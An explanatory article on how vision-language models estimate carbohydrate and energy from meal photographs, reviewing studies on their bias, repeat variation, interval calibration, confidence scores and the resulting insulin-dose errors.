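# Calibrated uncertainty when vision models estimate quantities that people and machines act on

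## From a photograph to a number to an action

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal large language model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People ask VLMs to describe pictures and to estimate quantities from them, such as the grams of carbohydrate in a lunch, the number of bolts in a tray, or the length of a pipe. The models usually answer with a point estimate, a single number like 45 g with no range around it.

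People and machines often act directly on that number. A person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, divides the grams of carbohydrate in a meal by a personal ratio and injects that many units of insulin. A robot opens its gripper to the estimated width. Any error in the estimate carries over into the action, so it matters whether the model can also reliably estimate how far off it may be, and what a system should do when that margin is large. Food is the best-studied case, and estimates of what is on a plate can be wrong for many reasons.

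### The estimation chain

*Food Portion Estimation* (Vinod and Zhu, 2026), a review of methods for assessing diets from photographs, divides the task into detecting the food, classifying it and estimating the portion. An insulin dose requires two further calculations. The food's carbohydrate content equals its volume times its density times its carbohydrate per gram, and the dose equals that content divided by the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers.

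A 240 ml mound of cooked rice weighs 160 g at about 0.67 g per ml, and contains 45 g of carbohydrate at 28 g per 100 g. Someone who needs one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate injects 4.5 units. Relative errors multiply from step to step, and the volume estimate is the most sensitive because volume grows with the cube of length. Overestimating the mound's width, depth and height by 10% each makes the volume 33% too large, which raises the carbohydrate estimate to 60 g and the dose to 6 units.

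A VLM can skip these steps and produce "45 g" directly from the image. So can the specialised networks that Vinod and Zhu describe, which map pixels to mass or energy without an intermediate 3D model. The answer is still right only if it matches the product of the real volume, density and composition.

The first possible error is misidentifying the food. Tahir and Loo (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Image-Based Food Recognition and Volume Estimation Methods*, list the long-standing difficulties: soups that look alike, recipes that vary by region, and hidden ingredients. No camera angle shows the filling of a burrito or the inner layers of a lasagne, and Vinod and Zhu note that models that guess at the hidden part often underestimate piled-up food.

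Some ingredients don't show in a photograph. In *OmniFood-Bench*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested six VLMs and describe one dish of sweet and sour pork in detail. OpenAI's gpt-5.1 named the dish correctly and listed pork, pineapple and peppers, but estimated about 30 g of carbohydrate, apparently from the batter and fruit, where the label gave over 80 g. The difference was sugar in a transparent glaze. The labels came from an existing image collection, with manual spot checks, so the 80 g is weaker evidence than a weighed and analysed meal would be. OpenAI has since replaced gpt-5.1 with its GPT-6 models, but the problem doesn't depend on the model's age. A better model can infer that a glazed dish contains sugar, but the picture still doesn't show how much.

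Recognising a dish is now easier than estimating its weight. In the same tests, gpt-5.1 picked the right cooking method for 79% of homemade dishes, but its portion weights for them were off by 61% on average.

Converting volume to mass then requires a density. A croissant and a bagel of equal volume differ considerably in weight, and Vinod and Zhu count this among the main unsolved problems. The US National Cancer Institute uses photographs to help people report portions, and Lian (2026) used these as test material in *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets*. One photograph of a quarter cup of chocolate drink powder stands for three similar products: cocoa powder, milk beverage powder and malted milk powder. The US food database lists that quarter cup as 44.0, 36.4 or 19.2 g, depending on the product, so the mass varies by a factor of 2.3 even though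 the volume is known exactly.

The last step before the dose, converting mass to carbohydrate, usually relies on a database entry for a standard version of the food, which may differ from the version on the plate.

### Scale ambiguity

The unknown size of the food deserves a closer look, because no amount of attention to the photograph removes it completely. In the pinhole model, the standard simplified description of a camera, light travels in straight lines through a single point. It follows that

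real size = image size × distance ÷ focal length,

where the focal length is a property of the lens. A photograph supplies the image size, and the phone may supply the focal length. The distance is missing.

An 18 cm side plate 40 cm from the lens and a 27 cm dinner plate 60 cm from it have the same ratio of size to distance, 0.45, so a lens with a focal length of 5 mm forms an image 2.25 mm wide of either plate. If the food is scaled up with the plate, the two photographs match. The lengths differ by a factor of 1.5, so the volumes differ by a factor of 1.5 cubed, or about 3.4. With the rice from before, the side plate holds 45 g of carbohydrate and the dinner plate about 150 g.

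Focal length adds another ambiguity. A point at sideways position X and distance Z lands at fX/Z in the image, where f is the focal length. Doubling X and Z together leaves that position unchanged, as with the two plates, and so does doubling f and Z together. *Metric3D* (2023), a method for recovering real distances from one picture, starts from the focal length problem, because a network that sees only the image gets contradictory training labels when identical pictures are labeled with different distances. The robot system in *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) takes the known focal length as an input for the same reason.

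In *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguish relative depth, which gets the order and proportions of a scene right up to an unknown factor, from metric depth, which is in metres. Modern networks estimate metric depth from statistical cues learned from very large collections of images. A VLM presumably does something similar with food, since forks, plates and grains of rice come in familiar sizes. These cues help a lot, but they are regularities, not measurements. For example, side plates and dinner plates are both common and have the same shape, so shape alone doesn't show how big a plate is.

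Lian fine-tuned DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, on 2,253 weighed cafeteria dishes photographed by one fixed overhead camera. He then tested it on photographs of whole foods beside a 25 mm coin, which he used to work out how wide each scene was. For the same object, the network estimated a lower weight when the scene was wider. It had learned how many grams went with a given patch of visible food at the training camera's distance, rather than size. Qwen3-VL-32B, the VLM in the comparison, showed no such dependence on framing but was still inaccurate. Its average error on those photographs was 40.5 g and the fine-tuned network's was 44.7 g, too close to tell which was more accurate.

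Ranking portions by weight is much easier than estimating their weight in grams. On studio photographs of foods it had never seen, Lian's network ranked the portions of each food with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Counting the pixels that were not white plate scored slightly higher, at 0.90.

### What more information would remove

Some of this uncertainty goes away if the system gets one more fact. A coin or bank card beside the plate supplies the scale, and a depth sensor or a second view can, in principle, do the same. Vinod and Zhu note that infrared depth sensors often fail on soup and shiny cutlery, that phone laser scanners smooth over grains of rice and count the gaps between them as food, and that people dislike walking round their dinner with a camera. A short text from the user, such as "sugar-free" or "cooked in butter", can settle questions about what is in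 the food that no sensor would.

Statisticians call uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce epistemic and the rest aleatoric. Which kind applies depends on the information available. Uncertainty about the sugar in the glaze is aleatoric for a model that must answer from one photograph, but epistemic for a system that can ask the cook. Training the model on other meals can improve its estimate for a typical glaze, but it can't reveal how much sugar is in this one.

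Some uncertainty remains no matter what anyone asks. In one exploratory part, *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026), a study of meal photographs from a feeding trial, asked for an estimate of the energy the person would leave uneaten, from only a photograph taken before the meal. A model can learn how much people tend to leave, but how much this person will leave is not yet settled when the photograph is taken.

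### Bias and repeat spread

VLMs often give different answers when sent the same photograph and prompt more than once. This variation, called the repeat spread, provides information about the model but none about the meal. Suppose a plate holds 60 g of carbohydrate and five identical queries return 44, 45, 45, 45 and 46 g. The repeat spread is tiny, but the answers are on average 15 g too low, and this average error is the bias. If the answers were instead 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 g, they would vary widely but their average would be exactly right.

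Averaging corrects the errors in the second set but not in the first. Yet someone without a kitchen scale will find the first set more convincing. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error regardless of direction, is similar for both, at 15 g for the first set and 12 g for the second.

Bias can also hide inside an average over many meals. On 1,000 studio photographs of 162 foods, the estimates of Lian's network came to 0.96 times the labelled mass on average, which looks nearly perfect. For white rice the ratio was 0.36. For saltine crackers it was 3.80. The ratio fell below 0.67 for 30% of the foods and above 1.5 for another 25%, so more than half of them were off by a factor of at least about 1.5. Dense foods tended to come out too low and light, bulky ones too high, as one would expect from a network that registers how much food is visible but not how heavy it is. Dividing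 every estimate by 0.96 left the MAE at 68.4 g, against 67.9 g before. (The labels were standard portion weights, not weighings, which adds some noise but hardly a factor of ten between rice and crackers.)

*Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* describes the same pattern for general-purpose models. A small average error may be good enough for a survey of a whole population's diet. But someone who eats rice most evenings gets the rice error each time, and opposite errors on other people's crackers don't cancel it.

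### Coverage, width and error ranking

A prediction interval replaces the single number with a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range. Intervals are calibrated when their coverage matches the stated probability, so that 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time.

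Intervals can reach high coverage simply by being wide. An interval from 0 to 500 g of carbohydrate will contain the truth for practically every dinner, but it won't help anyone choose a dose. Lian built 90% intervals for two models from their past errors on labelled photographs and tested both on the same 498 cafeteria dishes. The first model's intervals covered 91.2% of the dishes, with a median width of 95 g. The second model's covered 99.2%, with a median width of 258 g, so they were further from the 90% target and nearly three times as wide. Lian had set their width partly from errors on a harder set of photographs. Near-duplicates of many test dishes in the training data probably raised both coverage figures a little; on a set with few such duplicates, the first model's intervals covered 89.8%.

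Good average coverage can also hide problems at this level. Intervals that contain the true value for 99% of salads but only 60% of rice dishes may well have 90% coverage overall.

Calibration also differs from error ranking, which is how well a confidence signal sorts good estimates from bad ones. If a model reports 80% confidence in every estimate and 80% of them turn out to be acceptable, it is calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which plates to weigh. Suppose a second model reports 95% confidence for some plates and 85% for others, when only 70% and 40% of those estimates are acceptable. It is badly overconfident, but a system could still use its scores to send the 85% group to the kitchen scale. Labelled examples can also be used to correct its scores, for instance by mapping 95% to 70%. Rescaling can't help the first model rank its estimates, because its score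 is the same for every plate.

### From grams to insulin

The insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers for a given person. In an example for patients, the UCSF Diabetes Teaching Center calculates that 60 g of carbohydrate at a ratio of 1:10 calls for 6 units. At that ratio, a 20 g error in the carbohydrate estimate causes a 2-unit error in the dose.

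The same 20 g error changes the insulin dose by a different amount for another person. According to the UCSF centre, one unit generally covers 12 to 15 g of carbohydrate, but it can cover from 4 to 30 g or more. A 20 g error is 5 units at a ratio of 1:4 and two thirds of a unit at 1:30. The ratio can also change within a day; the centre's example is 1:8 at breakfast, 1:15 at lunch and 1:12 at dinner. The risk from a fixed tolerance in grams therefore varies between people and between meals.

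In the UCSF example, one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose by 50 mg/dl and the target before a meal is 120 mg/dl, so two surplus units would, on paper, take that person from the target to 20 mg/dl. Below 54 mg/dl the brain begins to run short of glucose, and a severe low can end in seizure, coma or death. The body's own hormones, a snack or a pump that suspends insulin may stop the fall well before 20. But injected insulin can't be removed, and McGill, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* that the rapid-acting kind often stays in the system for up to 5 hours. They cite 36 to 41 severe lows per 100 patient-years in type 1 diabetes, from all causes, not just miscounted meals.

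Leaving food on the plate has the same effect as overestimating the meal's carbohydrate. University of Iowa Health Care warns in *Insulin-to-carb ratios to calculate meal insulin doses with type 1 diabetes* that taking insulin for carbohydrate a person doesn't eat will cause low blood sugar when the insulin peaks.

Too little insulin leaves glucose high, but a later correction dose can usually bring it down, so a single underestimate of carbohydrate tends to be less harmful than an overestimate. Underestimates still carry risks. McGill and colleagues describe high glucose after meals as an independent risk factor for cardiovascular disease, and late corrections can add to insulin that is still active and cause low glucose. Most automated pumps still depend on the estimate because the user has to enter the carbohydrate.

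MAE does not capture this difference because it counts an estimate 20 g too high the same as one 20 g too low, so two estimators with the same MAE can carry quite different risks. An interval at least makes the problem visible. A range of 30 to 60 g means 3 to 6 units at 1:10, and the sensible dose within that range depends on how harmful each mistake would be as well as on which amount is most likely.

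## How far off current models are on weighed meals

The right width for a range such as 30 to 60 g depends on how far off the models usually are, which has to be measured on weighed meals. In a detailed recent study, *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (October 2026), Xiaomeng Li tested eight general-purpose VLMs from three companies on 802 weighed meals eaten by 152 adults. Li's company, which makes nutrition software, paid for the experiments, but the photographs, prompts and every model's answers are public.

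### Eight models, three ways of asking

The meals come from a feeding trial in Perth, Australia, where adults ate laboratory-prepared breakfasts, lunches and dinners on up to three days each. Staff weighed every food and drink and photographed the tray before and after each meal, and dietitians assigned the nutrient values. The median meal supplied 622 kcal, and people typically left about 6% of the energy uneaten.

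The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 luna, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. Li obtained the energy eaten in three ways:

- **One photo:** the model estimated the energy in the photograph taken before the meal, as if the person would eat everything.
- **Subtraction:** the model estimated the "before" and "after" photographs in separate requests, and Li subtracted one answer from the other.
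- **Two photos:** the model received both photographs in one request and estimated what the person had eaten.

The table gives the MAE per meal as a percentage of the average energy eaten, with the bias in brackets.

| Model | One photo | Subtraction | Two photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24.7 (−6.7) | 36.5 (−33.5) | 24.9 (−14.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.2 (+0.9) | 25.1 (−18.4) | 21.8 (−2.9) |
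| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.1 (+21.7) | 21.2 (+1.8) | 20.5 (+9.0) |
| GPT-6 luna | 23.9 (+4.3) | 26.2 (−17.6) | 21.0 (−6.1) |
| GPT-6.1 sol | 26.9 (+14.8) | 23.7 (−10.7) | 19.5 (+1.2) |
| GPT-6 astra | 27.6 (+16.4) | 22.5 (−7.7) | 19.0 (+5.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.9 (+7.9) | 18.5 (−8.1) | 16.7 (−2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.9 (+17.4) | 21.2 (+2.7) | 18.2 (+3.0) |

With one photo, the average error was 152 to 205 kcal per meal, depending on the model. According to Li, *Evaluating Large Multimodal Models for Nutrition Analysis* (2025), which introduced this dataset, found errors of 166 to 211 kcal for commercial models on the same photographs. A year of new models therefore barely reduced the error. Larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the smallest error in every column, ahead of Google's flagship, Argon.

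Subtraction underestimated intake for six of the eight models, because they still estimated hundreds of kilocalories for a nearly empty tray. Sending both photos together worked better and lowered the error for six models by 3 to 10 percentage points compared with one photo. But people in the trial ate about 87% of the energy served, and multiplying each one-photo estimate by 0.87 closed much of that gap for the models that had overestimated most. Compared with these scaled estimates, the second photo lowered the error by only 2 to 4 percentage points. It also comes too late for someone who injects insulin before eating.

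These averages roughly indicate how wide a calibrated interval would be. If errors follow a bell curve centred near zero, a 90% interval has to extend about twice the MAE on each side of the estimate. That is about 34% of an average meal's energy for Gemini 3.8 Flash with two photos, and 45% to 62% for the eight models with one photo.

### Two errors that cancel

Claude Sonnet 5.5 looks nearly unbiased with one photo, at +0.9%. Li split its error into two parts for the 764 meals where the energy served could be worked out:

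estimate − eaten = (estimate − served) + (served − eaten).

Sonnet's estimates were on average 104 kcal below the energy served, but people left 103 kcal, so the estimates were on average only 1 kcal below the energy eaten. The leftovers were about 13% of the food served, so Sonnet underestimated the full plate by about 13% too. For anyone who finishes the plate, the estimate would be too low by that whole amount.

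GPT-6 astra, by contrast, overestimated the food served by only 4 kcal on average, but because some food was left uneaten, it appeared to overestimate intake by 107 kcal. A test that scored only the average error in intake would rank Sonnet higher, although astra's estimates were closer on average to what was on the plate.

Errors in weight and energy per gram may also partly cancel out in the energy total. In another run with both photos, Gemini 4 Argon's energy total was 1.7% too low and its weight total 12.5% too low, which implies that it overestimated energy per gram by about 12%. All eight models underestimated the weight eaten, by 12% to 37%. Drinks may explain part of this, since they weigh a lot and often contain little energy.

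### Limits of agreement

An average error can hide large individual errors, so researchers comparing two measurement methods often report limits of agreement. These limits lie 1.96 standard deviations above and below the average difference between the methods. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits.

Li applied this to whole days, adding up breakfast, lunch and dinner for 148 days from 101 people. Before running any two-photo requests, Li decided that the average error over a day had to be within ±10% and the limits of agreement within ±30%. Neither threshold is a clinical standard, but the ±30% is close to what trained analysts achieved from participants' photographs in the same trial.

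After seeing the main results, Li made the ±10% requirement stricter by also requiring the 90% confidence interval of the average error to lie inside that range. Five models met it with two photos: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 luna, GPT-6.1 sol and both Gemini models. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash also met the ±30% requirement, with limits of −28% and +27%. The confidence intervals of both limits extend past 30%, so it may have passed by luck. Sonnet's average error was nearly the same as Flash's (−0.6% against −0.5%), but its limits were −41% and +40%.

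The limits describe errors as a share of the true value, but a user has only the estimate. If Gemini 3.8 Flash estimates 2,000 kcal for a day, an error of +27% would put the true figure at 2,000 ÷ 1.27, or about 1,570 kcal, and an error of −28% would put it at 2,000 ÷ 0.72, or about 2,780 kcal. The range extends further above the estimate than below it, so "2,000 plus or minus 28%" would be too low at both ends.

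Correcting the bias doesn't narrow this range much. Li adjusted each model using 20 meals from other participants. For Claude Opus 5.5, the average daily error fell from +12.1% to +0.5%, but the range only shrank from 74 to 67 percentage points, and for some other models it grew.

Repeating the request didn't help much either. Li sent the same two-photo request three times for each of 100 meals. Two answers for the same meal differed by 6% to 12% of its true energy on average, depending on the model, while the models' errors averaged 19% to 29%. Most of the error was therefore common to all three answers, and an interval based on their spread would be far too narrow. Reusing the same photographs also leaves out some of the variation a user would meet. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) found in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management* that the average estimates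 of two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, shifted when the camera angle or dish arrangement changed.

All of these runs used a low reasoning setting. On the same 100 meals, a high setting cut Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 4.2 percentage points. It changed the other seven models' errors by less than one point, at 1.1 to 4.3 times the cost.

### Carbohydrate

A model can estimate energy accurately and still get carbohydrate wrong. In Li's two-photo runs, seven models overestimated the carbohydrate eaten in a day by 11% to 25% on average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 was close to correct on average. Overestimating carbohydrate is more dangerous than underestimating it when the estimate is used to dose insulin.

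Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model on energy, had limits of agreement of −25% and +47% for carbohydrate. For a true value of 60 g, that means estimates of 45 to 88 g. At one unit of insulin per 10 g, the dose would be between 4.5 and 8.8 units when the correct dose is 6. These limits are for three meals added together, which lets some of the errors offset each other, so the limits for single meals are probably wider.

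All eight models underestimated protein, by 3% to 29% over a day, and did worst on protein-rich meals. They also overestimated intake on days with little food and underestimated it on days with a lot. Li takes both patterns as signs that the models' estimates lean towards a typical meal.

A test of commercial apps had better results for carbohydrate. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran photographs of 102 meals through MyFitnessPal, LoseIt!, CalAI and Appediet. epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026), a summary for doctors, reports that a research kitchen had weighed the ingredients to 0.1 g and that the meals averaged 918 kcal. All four apps underestimated calories, by an average of about 250 kcal for the best app and 345 kcal for the worst. They also underestimated fat by about 30 g per meal, which accounts for 270 kcal at 9 kcal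 per gram. Two apps had no significant carbohydrate error, and carbohydrate was the only quantity the apps estimated with reasonable consistency from meal to meal. The results come from a conference abstract and cover meals from one research diet.

The fat error was in the opposite direction in a Japanese hospital. *Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images* (2026) tested ten models and apps on 15 weighed meals. The three most accurate on energy were ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since replaced, and an app called Foodita. Their energy estimates were within 3% on average, but they overestimated fat by 24% to 30%. A system that assumed an ordinary amount of cooking fat would overestimate fat in lean hospital food and underestimate it in a rich research diet, which could explain both results. If so, a correction that works for one kitchen may increase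 errors for another. Li saw this in a side experiment, where a correction fitted to cafeteria dishes made every model's estimates of the Perth meals worse.

### How much of the error comes from the photograph

Part of the carbohydrate error remains even when a model is given the exact foods and amounts in a meal. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, gave four models written descriptions of 124 invented meals, with amounts such as "80 g of whole wheat pasta" and no photographs. The models therefore only had to do the last step of the estimation chain, converting mass to carbohydrate. Two paediatric diabetes doctors and a nutritionist worked out the reference values from food databases.

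ChatGPT-5 was off by 2.7 g on average, with limits of agreement of about −8 and +7 g. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet had average errors of 4.8 to 6.0 g, but their limits were around 20 g or more in each direction. Most of the meals were small, with a median of 30 g of carbohydrate. On meals above 50 g, Claude's average error rose to 18.5 g, while ChatGPT's was 4.0 g. Newer models have replaced all four, and the test is weak evidence about estimates from photographs. But it shows that a user who weighs everything can still get an inaccurate carbohydrate figure from the lookup.

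In *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, Lian, Lian and colleagues (2026), a Singapore hospital team, tested ChatGPT-5 on photographs of 150 weighed foods and dishes. These averaged 35 g of carbohydrate, about the same as the written meals. ChatGPT-5's average error was 8.7 g, roughly three times its error on the written descriptions. It came within 10 g for 69% of the foods, compared with 98% of the written meals. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different foods and reference values. The Singapore team also left out soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauce because their portions are hard to judge by eye, and including them would probably have raised the error.

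ChatGPT-5 overestimated these foods by 2.8 g on average, and the reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 g. A calibrated 90% interval for an estimate of 38 g would therefore run from about 17 to 53 g. At one unit of insulin per 10 g, the dose would range from 1.7 to 5.3 units.

### Plates with several items

Composite meals are harder to estimate than simple foods. NutriDish, the specialised app in the Singapore study, uses a reference object and photographs from two angles. Its average error was 4.1 g for simple foods and 8.6 g for composite meals. Some of that increase comes from composite meals containing more carbohydrate, but the median percentage error also rose, from 11% to 17%.

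OmniFood-Bench, the test by Jiang and colleagues, shows a much steeper decline. As the number of components on a plate rose from one to six, all six models' accuracy in estimating portions fell towards zero. If a plate counts as correct only when every component is correct, much of this decline comes from having more components to get right. A model that estimates 60% of individual components correctly would get all six right about 5% of the time, even if no component became harder to judge.

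The percentages in that test also look worse than Li's. Portion weights were off by 47% to 63% on restaurant food and by 100% to 196% on raw fruit and vegetables. A 5 g garnish estimated at 15 g counts as a 200% error, though it hardly affects the dose. Some of the measured error may also come from mistakes in the labels. A dose depends on the total, so an overestimate of the potatoes can offset an underestimate of the bread, but errors from a misjudged plate size add up because they push every item in the same direction.

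### Whether errors average out

Errors in photo estimates partly average out over weeks, so a diet record can tolerate some wrong meals. Averaging reduces the part of the error that changes from day to day, but Li found that errors on different days from the same person were correlated, with coefficients between 0.15 and 0.53. Some people's meals were consistently estimated too high or too low.

The effect on a longer record follows from a standard formula:

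variance of a person's average error over n days = variance between people + (variance within a person ÷ n).

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Li's figures imply a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points within a person and 8 between people. Averaging 30 days would narrow the range for one person from about ±27% to about ±17%, and more days would hardly narrow it further. This extrapolates from at most three days per person, all with food from the same kitchen. Still, a month of photographs would probably give a useful average for a large group and a much rougher one for any individual. Even the group result would understate the differences between light and heavy eaters, because the models overestimate small intakes and underestimate large ones.

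Estimation errors that cancel out on average can still harm someone who uses the estimates to dose insulin. If the lunch dose is too large, a dose that is too small at dinner doesn't undo the low blood sugar in the afternoon. ChatGPT-5 missed by more than 10 g of carbohydrate on 31% of the Singapore foods, so someone who ate three such dishes a day would get an error of that size about once a day. At one unit of insulin per 10 g, each of those errors equals more than one unit, although the average overestimate is only 0.3 units.

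The errors in these studies vary with the food, the size of the meal and the kitchen, so no single insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio can correct for them. A constant percentage error would do less harm, because people adjust their ratio until their doses work, which would compensate for the error.

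## The same meal photograph sent hundreds of times

Adjusting the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio cannot correct for a model that gives a different number each time it receives the same photograph. Li measured this variation with three requests per meal. In April 2026 Tim Street, who writes the diabetes technology blog Diabettech, published a preprint based on about 500 requests per meal to each model. He describes the results on the blog in *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*.

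### 26,904 answers to 13 photographs

Street sent phone photographs of 13 real meals to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All three companies have since released newer models. He used the same prompt every time, adapted from iAPS, an open-source system that automates insulin delivery.

He also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to 0.01, according to the methods section that YeGoblynQueenne quoted on the forum Hacker News. That is close to the minimum, but models keep some randomness even under settings meant to remove it, as Wang and colleagues note. Rounding is one likely cause. A provider's computers process many requests together, and the mix of requests can change the last decimal places of a calculation. When two words are almost equally likely to come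 next, that change can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on it.

The table gives each model's coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of its answers to one photograph divided by their average. It also gives the gap between the highest and lowest answers to one photograph, converted to insulin at one unit per 10 g of carbohydrate.

| Model | CV, median photograph | Gap, median photograph | Gap, worst photograph |
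|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

Claude was by far the most consistent, with about a quarter of the Gemini models' variation. Even so, its answers to one photograph differed by up to 136 g.

These gaps are larger than a user would usually see, because each is between the highest and lowest of about 500 answers. If answers follow a bell curve, 500 of them span about six standard deviations, but two picked at random differ by only 1.1 standard deviations on average. For a 60 g meal and a CV of 11%, two answers would typically be about 7 g apart, or 0.7 units. Newer models still show this variation. The differences Li found between repeated energy estimates correspond to a CV of roughly 5% to 11%.

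The 42.9 units come from a photograph of paella. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates for it ranged from 55 to 484 g, so the dose at 1:10 would range from 5.5 to 48.4 units. Street calls this a potential fatality. A reader replied, fairly, that nobody should enter 480 g into a pump if they have never eaten 480 g. A simple upper limit in the software would also catch such an answer. But neither the user's judgment nor the limit would catch an answer of 110 g for a plate that the model usually estimates at 80 g. The app shows only one number, so the user can't tell whether it is typical.

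The paella was a restaurant dish, and Street had no reference value for it. The repeated answers therefore show how much the estimates vary, but not which were close to the true value.

Part of the variation comes from the model identifying the food differently from one query to the next. In 17.4% of its answers about a cheese sandwich, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed deli meat that wasn't there. This mistake is fairly harmless because meat contains hardly any carbohydrate, but a switch between fish and breaded chicken would not be. Repeating the query can reveal an identification that keeps changing, but not one that is wrong in the same way every time. Street found several of these consistent errors, including Claude calling a Bakewell tart a "Linzer torte" in all 510 of its answers.

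### The cheese sandwich

Street made the sandwich with two thick slices of white bread. The packet listed 20 g of carbohydrate per slice and cheddar adds almost none, so the true value was about 40 g. Claude and both Gemini models estimated about 28 g. Claude's CV over 510 queries was 0.3%, a standard deviation of less than 0.1 g, but its estimates were 12 g too low. A 90% interval calculated from that spread would run from about 27.9 to 28.1 g and miss the true value by more than 80 times its half-width.

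At 1:10, someone who relied on the estimate would inject 1.2 units too little. Asking again would only make them more confident in it.

Checking with a different company's model wouldn't necessarily have helped either, since Claude and Gemini agreed. Two ordinary slices of white bread contain roughly 28 g, so the models' estimates may all have been based on a standard loaf, without accounting for the thickness of this one. Models trained on similar pictures and nutrition tables can easily make the same error, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

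GPT-5.4 overestimated instead. Its estimates varied a lot and averaged 74 g, which would mean 3.4 units too many. The average over all four models is 39.5 g, which is almost exactly right, but only because GPT-5.4's large overestimate offset the other three models' underestimates.

Street tried the sandwich again in June 2026 with Carbetic, an app that takes three photographs from different angles and advertises "3D scanning". Diabettech's *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting* reports that five attempts differed by up to 6 g, and its percentages imply a range of about 16 to 22 g. Across the sandwiches, cakes, sausage rolls and cooked meals he tried, the app underestimated portion size by 17% on average and carbohydrate by 38.5%. The portion error accounts for less than half of the carbohydrate error, so the app probably also assumed too little carbohydrate per gram.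 This was an informal test of a few foods, but it suggests that extra camera angles don't fix errors in converting mass to carbohydrate.

### The confidence scores

The iAPS prompt includes a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each food item, and all four models supplied one every time. The average score was 0.78 for GPT-5.4, 0.80 for Claude and 0.91 for both Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 86% of food items a score above 0.9, although its answers varied the most.

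Street reports correlations of −0.01 for Claude, −0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, −0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.17 for GPT-5.4, in a column headed "Correlation with actual accuracy". If the heading is literal, higher confidence went with slightly worse estimates. But researchers often correlate confidence with the size of the error instead, and in that case higher confidence went with slightly better estimates. The heading alone doesn't show which calculation Street used. Either way the correlations are weak, since even −0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

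Street concludes that the confidence scores can't be used to filter out bad estimates. He calls Claude's scores misleading, because its average error was 17.3 g when its confidence was above 0.85 and 9.1 g when it was lower. But he had reference values for only nine of the 13 meals, and 500 answers to one photograph are nearly copies of each other, so the correlations rest on about nine independent cases rather than thousands. With nine cases, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.66 and +0.66. One or two meals could also account for the whole difference between 17.3 and 9.1 g.

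The study shows that the scores can't be taken at face value, though not that they are useless for ranking errors. Claude reported about 0.80 both for a bakery cookie, where its average error was 1.9 g, and for the cheese sandwich, where it was 12 g. It is also unclear what the 0.80 is a probability of, since the prompt attaches it to a food item and not to a margin such as "within 10 g".

The scores may partly reflect how recognisable a food looks. Claude's lowest average score was 0.65, for churros, the food it misidentified most. Its score for a crema catalana was 0.92, although it called the dessert a crème brûlée every time. The two custards look alike and have similar ingredients, so the wrong name matters little here, but neither name indicates how much custard is in the dish.

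### What 13 meals can support

The reference values vary in quality. Street used the bread's packet label for the cheese sandwich and a soup with bread. He weighed or measured a Bakewell tart, a cookie and a breakfast burrito. He estimated the portions himself for a roast dinner, chilli with rice and a stuffed pork loin, and judged everything by eye for the churros. The pizza, eggs benedict, crema catalana and paella had no reference value.

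Street calculated the risk to insulin users from the five meals with labels or measured portions, again at 1:10. All of Claude's answers led to doses within 2 units of the right one. The error exceeded 2 units in 37% of GPT-5.4's answers and 12% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and it exceeded 5 units in 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst answer would have led to an overdose of 11.3 units for a meal with 34 g of carbohydrate.

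These percentages apply only to these five meals. Each photograph supplies about a fifth of the answers, so one difficult photograph can contribute up to 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4 overestimated the five meals by 1.2 units on average, and the cheese sandwich accounts for more than half of that.

Claude's 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it looks for the same reason. Its answers to one photograph hardly vary, so about 2,500 successful answers amount to five successes on five meals. Even if its true failure rate were 45% of meals, it would still succeed on all five about one time in twenty. Its 13.6-unit gap must come from one of the other eight photographs, because answers that are all within 2 units of the right dose can't be more than 4 units apart.

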